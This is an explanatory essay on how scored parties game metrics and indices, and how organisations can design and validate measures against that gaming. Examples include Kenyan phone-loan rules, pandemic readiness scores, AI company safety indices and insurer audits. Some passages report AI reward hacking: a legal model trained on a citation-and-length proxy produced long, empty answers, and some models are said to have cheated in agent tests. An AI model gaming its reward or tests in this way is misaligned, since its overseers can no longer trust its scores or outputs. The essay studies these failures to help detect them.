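Blocking half of the gaming raises the effort that teams put into it by about 11%, because the company now pays more than twice as much per point. The company has to block three-quarters before that effort falls back to its original level. But decisions get more accurate as the company blocks more, so the extra gaming is not usually a reason to keep a bad metric, though it is a reason to worry about wasted time or harmful kinds of gaming.

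Gans and Kominers find that average gaming falls steadily as the metric gets cleaner if a fixed number of places are allotted by rank, as when a buyer always hires the ten highest-scoring contractors. This is because there are still ten contracts to win, however much the buyer trusts the score.

### Secret weights

Another common proposal is to keep the formula secret. If no team knew which features counted, none could aim at them, and the weights from the old data would still be right, but some teams will find out.

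Ball leaves open how secrecy affects accuracy, but points out that it could reduce accuracy if people form different beliefs about the rule. Suppose all teams have δ = 3 and the weight is 1. With a public rule, every team distorts by 3 and the company can subtract it, so the error is zero. If the rule is secret and half the teams discover it, those teams distort by 3 and the rest don't distort at all. The error is then 2.25, more than twice what it would be if the company ignored the feature. Secrecy has created a difference between the teams, which favours those with inside contacts or the money for consultants.

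People also have a claim to know how an organisation judges them. Without the rules, they cannot easily spot a mistake in their score or challenge it. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. Secrecy also makes little sense for most safety and compliance scores, because the organisation wants people to follow the rules. The US Defense Department, for example, has to tell contractors which 110 security requirements it wants them to meet.

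It seems better to publish the requirements and the weights, and keep secret only which items an inspector will check. This puts very little burden on an honest contractor. The case for secrecy is stronger when the score uses features that merely correlate with quality and that nobody wants people to change, such as how often a loan applicant sends text messages.

### A field experiment in Kenya

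In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested both approaches with real money, in what they believe is the first field experiment to use weights that anticipate gaming. They imitated the phone apps that many Kenyans use to borrow money, which set loan amounts partly by how an applicant uses the phone. Borrowers have learned to exploit these apps. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2018), retells a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

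The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, whose phones ran an app that recorded calls, texts and other behaviour. The experiment had three steps:

1. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment whatever they did. This showed their normal behaviour, which the researchers compared with survey answers about income and other characteristics.
2. In other weeks, the app paid participants for changing one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. From the responses, the researchers estimated how costly each behaviour was to change. Outgoing calls were about 14 times as costly as outgoing texts by their measure, and the people best at gaming (the 90th percentile) found it twice as easy as the worst (the 10th).
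3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, or some other characteristic. It randomly used either a standard rule, fitted to normal behaviour, or a robust rule that took the estimated costs into account. It also randomly either disclosed the rule or kept it secret.

The 2023 revision of the 2018 paper gives these rules and results for income. The error is the typical gap between what the rule paid a person and what the researchers wanted to pay, given that person's actual income.

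| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment per call made | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Payment per text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Payment per text received | +0.07 cents | 0 |
| Payment per evening text, sent or received | 0 | −0.12 cents |
| Error on normal behaviour | $3.57 | $3.58 |
| Error with the rule secret | $3.55 | $3.53 |
| Error with the rule disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |

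The robust rule was slightly worse on normal behaviour and 5% better once participants knew the rules. The 5% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 164 weekly results for income. The robust rule mostly reduced the weight on texts, which are cheap to send, and left the weight on calls nearly unchanged.

In the 2025 version, Björkegren and colleagues report that disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and of the robust rules by 9.3% across all the characteristics they tested. Switching to robust rules therefore removed 59% of the loss from disclosure. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss.

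Secrecy worked well in this experiment. Participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded, though these changes were not statistically significant. But participants had little opportunity to learn the rule. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the disclosed rule for the same characteristic. A contractor who gets a score every year and can compare it with other contractors' scores would probably learn much more.

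The phone-use features were also weak predictors even before anyone gamed them, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income. The experiment therefore shows how much gaming worsened rules that were already poor. It is weaker evidence about an index whose components predict quality well.

### Refitting, dropping features and guessing the costs

The researchers also simulated the alternatives. In one invented example with three features, a standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 on the data used to fit it and 3,961 once people responded to it. Repeated refitting changed the error to 626, then 4,332, then 619, and it was still swinging after a thousand rounds. The robust rule had an error of 9.16 on the original data and 1.94 once people responded. An analyst who compared the two rules on the original data would have chosen the standard one, which had the much larger error in use.

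Refitting did better in simulations based on the Kenyan data. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The rule that predicted intelligence eventually did worse than it had before the first refit. Dropping the easily changed behaviours reduced gaming but also removed useful predictors, which in some cases made the predictions worse overall.

A robust rule needs estimates of how hard each feature is to distort, and few organisations will run an experiment to get them. Björkegren and colleagues instead surveyed 171 people, including researchers and online workers, whose estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. According to the 2026 appendix, weights based on these estimates would still have achieved about 80% of the predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence. Even a rough ranking of which components are easy to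 distort may therefore be worth having, though the evidence is limited to these two outcomes.

### What the models leave out

The largest omission from these models is real improvement. Frankel and Kartik assume that everything a team does to raise the feature is pure gaming, and Ball's score is designed to discourage distortion rather than encourage useful work. This is reasonable for phone calls, which don't make anyone richer. It is often wrong for test coverage or security repairs, where a reward can prompt work that makes the release safer.

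Suppose that in the one-feature example half of each team's response is a real improvement, so that quality is η + d/2. The most accurate committed weight is then 0.78 instead of 0.59. If all of the response is real, the most accurate weight is 1, the weight from the old data. These weights are chosen only to make the decision accurate. A company that also values the improvement may want a higher weight, as long as the extra effort is not taken away from something more important that the index leaves out.

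The calculations also assume that good and bad teams are equally able to distort their features. If better teams find it easier to raise a feature, the rise is a sign of quality, and Björkegren and colleagues note that their method can then increase the feature's weight. If the worst teams are the best at gaming, the feature is less informative than the example suggests, and a high value could even count against a team.

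The models also fit pass marks poorly. A bonus that rises with every point gives all teams the same reason to add another point, but a pass mark mainly motivates the teams just below it. Lowering a component's weight can still reduce the reward for distorting it, but the 0.59 in the example has no direct equivalent with a pass mark.

A company could copy the Kenyan experiment by offering randomly chosen teams a small bonus for raising each component and recording how much it rose. The company would learn which components respond most to money, but not how much of the rise was real. If test coverage went up by ten points, someone would still have to read the new tests, or measure how many planted faults they catch, before deciding whether to lower or raise the weight on coverage.

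## Testing whether a score still tracks the property

Choosing good weights requires knowing how closely each component tracks the property, and that relationship can change once a bonus depends on the score. To find out whether the index still tracks the property, a company has to compare it with data that was not used to calculate it.

For the invented index, the obvious test is whether releases with higher scores fail less often after they ship. The company could record each release's score on the day it ships and count serious failures over the next six months. It should define a serious failure before looking at the data, because someone who tries twenty definitions will probably find one that agrees with the index. It also has to allow for how many people use each release, because more users report more faults. This may partly explain why packages with better OpenSSF Scorecard results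 had more reported vulnerabilities.

The pass mark also makes the index harder to test, because releases below 80 do not ship and nobody learns how they would have performed. Suppose that the index and later reliability are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 across all releases, and that the higher-scoring half ships. Among the shipped releases, the correlation is only about 0.33. The company would need about 70 shipped releases to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the 5% significance level, compared with 29 releases if it could observe them all. It could learn more by occasionally giving a small group of users a release that narrowly missed the mark.

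### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and so got a more public test than most indices do. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and the average score was 40.2. Its makers answered 140 questions about each country from public sources and grouped the answers into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020, *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*).

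The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In late February 2020, President Trump cited the American ranking as evidence that the country was well prepared. By June, both countries were among the worst hit. New Zealand was doing far better than expected from its score of 54.0, and Jamaica (29.0) and Fiji (25.7) had almost eliminated the virus.

Kaiser and colleagues also compared the index with a ranking of countries by their pandemic results. Only 20 of 178 countries were within 20 places of their index rank. About 39 would be that close by chance if the rankings were unrelated, and 20 would be if one were the exact reverse of the other. The result therefore fits the inverted relation they describe, though other patterns could also produce it.

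Critics blame the way the index was built. They say some indicators could score only 0 or 100 while others used the whole range, the weights were arbitrary, and the index left out political leadership and experience of earlier epidemics. Kaiser and colleagues go further and doubt that any global index can guide decisions in a crisis, because combining so many judgements into one number hides how uncertain they are.

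But deaths per million in June 2020, the main outcome they used, was a poor test. The pandemic was only a few months old and had reached countries at different times. COVID-19 is also much more dangerous to old people, and countries differ in the share of deaths they record. Suppose two countries respond equally well and 10% of people in each catch the virus, which kills 3% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of the rest. If 20% of people in the first country and 5% in the second are over 65, the first has 680 deaths per million and the second has 245. If the second country also records only one death in three, its official figure is 82, and it appears to have done eight times better.

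High-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better death records, so raw death counts make the index look worse than it is. In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the index, published an analysis in *BMJ Global Health* that used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had fared better.

Another defence is that the index measured what countries could do, not what their leaders chose to do. Kaiser and colleagues accept that some governments may have wasted their advantages, but object that the index was supposed to capture the facts that mattered. Both points seem fair, because the score may measure laboratories, hospitals and plans reasonably well and still be a bad basis for predicting that a country will cope, which is how Trump used it. Gaming probably played little part, since there is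 not much evidence that governments used the index to make policy.

### How two indices score AI companies

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

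The average had been 58 a year earlier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy, so the drop does not mean that companies disclosed a third less. Disclosure did fall in some cases. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure safety practices more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from public documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades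 in each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero, then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | No |
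| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F | No |

Existential safety here means preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety, and in the overall average the higher score partly offsets the lower one.

Every company that answered the survey also scored higher than every company that did not, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to give credit for, and it is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

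### Disclosure and safe conduct

The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company that is open about bad practices can rightly score higher than one that is secretive about good ones. Wan and colleagues report that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers. That effort makes a company more transparent if what it publishes is true, but it does not make the company's models safer.

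This is a bigger problem for the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies control what they disclose. It also cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The safety index has an indicator for internal monitoring, so reviewers who had only public documents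 and survey answers could easily have rated Anthropic too highly on it.

METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. A company can avoid disasters for reasons unrelated to its safety practices, which makes it harder to validate a score against outcomes. A year without a catastrophe at a highly rated company is very little evidence that the rating is right.

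More common kinds of misbehaviour make a better test. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open-weight models (those whose developers publish the trained parameters) doing worst. On the transparency index, developers of open models tended to score higher than others. The two results cover different sets of companies, and the open developers' high average comes mostly from IBM and AI21 Labs, but they are a reason not to treat openness as a sign of safe behaviour.

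A single grade per company can also hide differences between that company's models. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the newer Gemini 4 Neon, so a single score for Google could not predict both models' behavior.

There seem to be no documented cases of a company gaming either index. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an index that cannot verify companies' claims would probably miss false ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that incentives affect the results. The five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all landed in the middle, perhaps because large companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. A company could respond to that incentive without gaming the index, by disclosing just enough to avoid a low rank.

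### Keeping a measure out of the index

An organization can detect gaming by tracking a second measure of the same property that is outside the index and carries no reward. For example, someone outside the development teams could calculate a mutation score for each release while the index still uses test coverage. If coverage rises and the mutation score does not, the new tests may be checking very little.

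The company needs data from before the bonus started to know how the two measures normally move together. Suppose that each extra point of coverage used to come with 0.8 points of mutation score. After the bonus starts, average coverage rises by 15 points, so the mutation score should rise by 12, but it rises by only 2. If mutation scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and the company has 20 releases from each period, a shortfall that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With five releases from each period, it would occur by chance about one time in five.

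Even a statistically clear gap can be a false alarm, because the teams may have written sound tests for code where many of the planted faults do not change what the program does. The gap gives the company a reason to read a sample of the new tests, but it does not prove that anyone padded them.

The held-out measure also has to rely on different features from the index. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a diagnostic that failed because it resembled the score it was meant to check. Sahoo and Shenk trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. Their diagnostic used the same three features to measure how lawyerly an answer looked, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. As the answers grew longer, the diagnostic rose nearly to its maximum and stopped distinguishing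 good answers from bad ones.

A measure can also stay useful because nobody can rehearse its exact cases. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents follow rules under pressure, such as an urgent request from a senior manager. A program generates each scenario when the test begins, including mock databases and files, so an agent cannot have memorised it. The test then checks the agent's whole record of actions against the rules, because the final result alone would not reveal a skipped consent check. An agent could still learn to handle this type of test, but that is harder to do without learning to follow the rules.

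### Watching the correlation over time

If outcomes arrive regularly, the company can keep recalculating their correlation with the score. Sahoo and Shenk call their version the Goodhart Divergence Metric:

GDM = correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the last 128 answers

The proxy rewards citations, jargon and length. The true reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the average proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, and GDM ended at −0.020.

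Accuracy on new questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. It used that form 90% of the time before training and 11% afterwards. The model had to put its answer last and could write only 256 tokens (word fragments), so at least part of the drop came from long responses running out of space. This was one training run of one model, and the result shows more about the effects of rewarding length than about legal reasoning.

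GDM gave the right warning here, but it has two weaknesses. It stayed near zero throughout training, so it showed that the proxy was bad but not that its relation to the property had broken down. It also does not detect inflation that affects everyone equally, because adding 10 false points to every team's index does not change the index's correlation with later failures.

A second measure, the Regret Gap, deals with equal inflation by comparing levels:

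RG = rise in the proxy − α × rise in the true reward

Here α is the number of proxy points that went with one point of true reward early in training. The gap, the part of the proxy's rise that the true reward doesn't explain, ended at about 1.1 points. The calculation assumes that the proxy and the true reward moved together at first, which is doubtful in this experiment.

Rolling correlations need a lot of data. A company with 24 releases a year would take more than five years to collect 128 outcomes. Suppose it uses the last 20 releases instead and sounds an alarm when the correlation falls below 0.2. If the true correlation is still 0.5, each separate batch of 20 has about a 7% chance of triggering a false alarm. If the true correlation has fallen to 0.1, the alarm goes off only about two-thirds of the time.

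The correlation can also fall because all the releases have become similar. If every release scores between 81 and 84, random error may account for most of the remaining differences, even if all the releases are better than before. Before suspecting anyone of gaming the score, the company should check whether the spread of scores has narrowed.

### Finding who is most willing to game

The methods above can suggest that a score no longer tracks the property, but they don't identify who is responsible. In *Who's Gaming the System?*, Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) try to rank the scored parties by their willingness to game, so that auditors can start with the most willing. Their main example is US health insurers, which receive more public money for customers with more reported diagnoses. Reporting diagnoses that patients do not have costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year.

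In their model, each insurer chooses the rate of diagnoses d that maximises:

R(d) − λ × c(d − d*)

R is the payment, d* is the true rate among the insurer's customers, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ is the insurer's reluctance to game. An auditor sees the reported rate d but not d*, so they can't calculate λ. A high reported rate might mean exaggeration or sicker customers.

One of their examples has two insurers, with R(d) = d and c equal to the square of the exaggeration. Each insurer then adds 1/(2λ) to the true rate. Insurer A, with λ = 10, adds 5 percentage points, and insurer B, with λ = 30, adds 1.7. But A has healthier customers:

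| | Reported rate for A's customers (true rate 5%) | Reported rate for B's customers (true rate 12%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer A | 10.0% | 17.0% |
| Insurer B | 6.7% | 13.7% |

An auditor sees only that A reports 10.0% for its own customers and B reports 13.7% for its own, and would suspect B. Comparing the insurers on the same customers reveals that A exaggerates more. The other two figures are counterfactual, so the auditor has to estimate them:

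1. Collect each customer's age, medical history and other characteristics, along with the insurer and the reported diagnosis.
2. Fit a model that predicts the diagnosis from the characteristics and the insurer.
3. Use it to predict what each insurer would have reported for the same customers.
4. Rank the insurers by those predictions, and audit the ones with the highest rates first.

Chang and colleagues prove that this gives the right ranking if all insurers face the same payments and costs, each has some chance of serving any kind of customer, and the data include everything that affects both a customer's choice of insurer and their health. Any difference that remains must be due to gaming.

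In simulated data with 20 parties, auditing the seven that a causal method ranked most suspicious found 86% of the five worst offenders on average. Choosing seven by how unusual their data were found 52%, and choosing them at random would find 35%. The causal method lost its advantage when the parties served similar populations.

The real-world evidence is much weaker. A test on data from 37,893 people in Medicare treated each US state as a party and compared the method's ranking of states with 104 statistics about state healthcare. The strongest positive correlation was with the share of outpatient therapy providers that are run for profit (0.29, p = 0.036). This fits the suspicion that profit encourages gaming, but with 104 comparisons, about four would reach that level of significance by chance. The ranking also can't be checked directly, because nobody knows which states exaggerated the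 most.

The most worrying false alarm is one that flags a party for doing better work. A doctor who screens more patients for diabetes will find more real cases and look like someone inventing them. A software team that reviews more of its changes than other teams on similar projects may just be more careful. Chang and colleagues suggest first running the method in the background, with nobody acting on its results. Even after that, it seems suitable only for choosing whom to audit, and a company should not cut a team's bonus because of its place in the ranking.

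### Why a narrow confidence interval is not validity

Some index makers now publish a margin of error. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) do this for a score that combines a model's accuracy, explainability and robustness. They draw 2,000 random samples from the test cases, recalculate all three components for each, and measure how much the score varies.

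Using the same sample for all three components matters because their errors are correlated. If the components contribute equally to the uncertainty, the correct interval is wider than one that ignores the correlations by a factor of:

√(1 + 2 × average correlation)

In one example, the average correlation is about 0.35, which makes the factor 1.3. In simulations, 95% intervals computed with the shared samples contained the true score 94% to 97% of the time. Intervals that treated the components as independent contained it anywhere from 80% to nearly 100% of the time.

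The "true score" in these tests is the value that the same formula would give with unlimited data of the same kind. It may be far from the actual level of the property. Suppose a model scores 84 with a margin of 4 points on 300 test cases, but its real level of safety on the same scale is 70. With 1,200 cases, the margin shrinks to 2 points and the score stays near 84, so the company becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

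The delivery-fee test with no assertions is an extreme case. It covers 100% of the function's lines every time it runs, so its coverage has no margin of error, yet it caught none of the planted faults.

A margin of error is still useful for other purposes, such as keeping a company from treating scores of 81 and 79 as different when the measurement cannot separate them. Sokolov and colleagues note that "compliance score" is already the name for a statistical composite.

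### Manheim's advice on designing metrics

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends looking for these problems before a metric is used. The designers should first agree on what they want, because no formula can measure a goal they have not settled. They should then work out what causes what. For example, a teacher may notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, but awarding marks for questions will probably produce useless questions.

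The next step is *pre-gaming*, in which the designers imagine how they would cheat the metric and fix the weaknesses they find. For the invented index, an hour of this would probably reveal tests without assertions and approvals from reviewers who hadn't read what they approved. Manheim warns against fixing every loophole with a detailed rule, because such rules can leave people no room to do the job well. He also advises setting a date to review the metric, because even a good one tends to go wrong as behaviour changes.

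Several of his other suggestions make gaming harder at some cost:

- Adding measures reduces the neglect of whatever the index omits, but not if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more school subjects does not help if pupils cheat in every test.
- Secret measures work best once, like exam questions. After that, people start to infer them from who gets rewarded.
- Choosing some of the weights after the work is finished stops people from aiming at them, but it can look unfair and gives whoever chooses the weights an opportunity for favouritism.
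- Human judgement can notice sloppy work that a count would reward. It also takes time and encourages people to flatter their assessors.
- Paying for reaching a standard, instead of for every extra point, reduces the pressure to push the measure to extremes. It also removes the reason to do better than the standard.

Manheim also recommends random weights, though Ball's model gives some reason to doubt that they reduce gaming.

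### When the check becomes a target

One objection to all these checks is that they will stop working once people know that something depends on them. Manheim gives the example of England's phonics check, which researchers developed to identify young children at risk of reading problems but which soon became a way to judge schools and teachers. If a software company disciplined teams whose mutation scores lagged behind their coverage, the teams would look for ways to raise those scores, such as declaring more of the surviving faults harmless.

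No check is permanently safe, but the pressure to game one depends on the consequences of a poor result. If a poor result leads only to a closer look, an honest team loses a few hours and has little reason to distort the result. A dishonest team does have a reason, so someone outside the team should calculate the measure and draw a new sample each time. Manheim suggests using some measures only for feedback, for instance to find people who are doing well and could mentor others.

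The objection also matters less when the check is close to the property itself. For the legal model, Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a reward for correct answers. Even if that reward counts as a new target, a model that pursues it has to get more answers right. They calculate that the reward would have to be worth about 2 points before a short correct answer could compete with a long, empty one.

Failure records collected after a release give a software company something similar to an answer key. The company could hold back part of each bonus until it has six months of these records. Manheim notes that delayed rewards may motivate people less. Teams might also be tempted to leave failures unrecorded, as the police officers Campbell described did with crimes, so the company would need to get its records from customers or automatic monitoring, not from the teams themselves.
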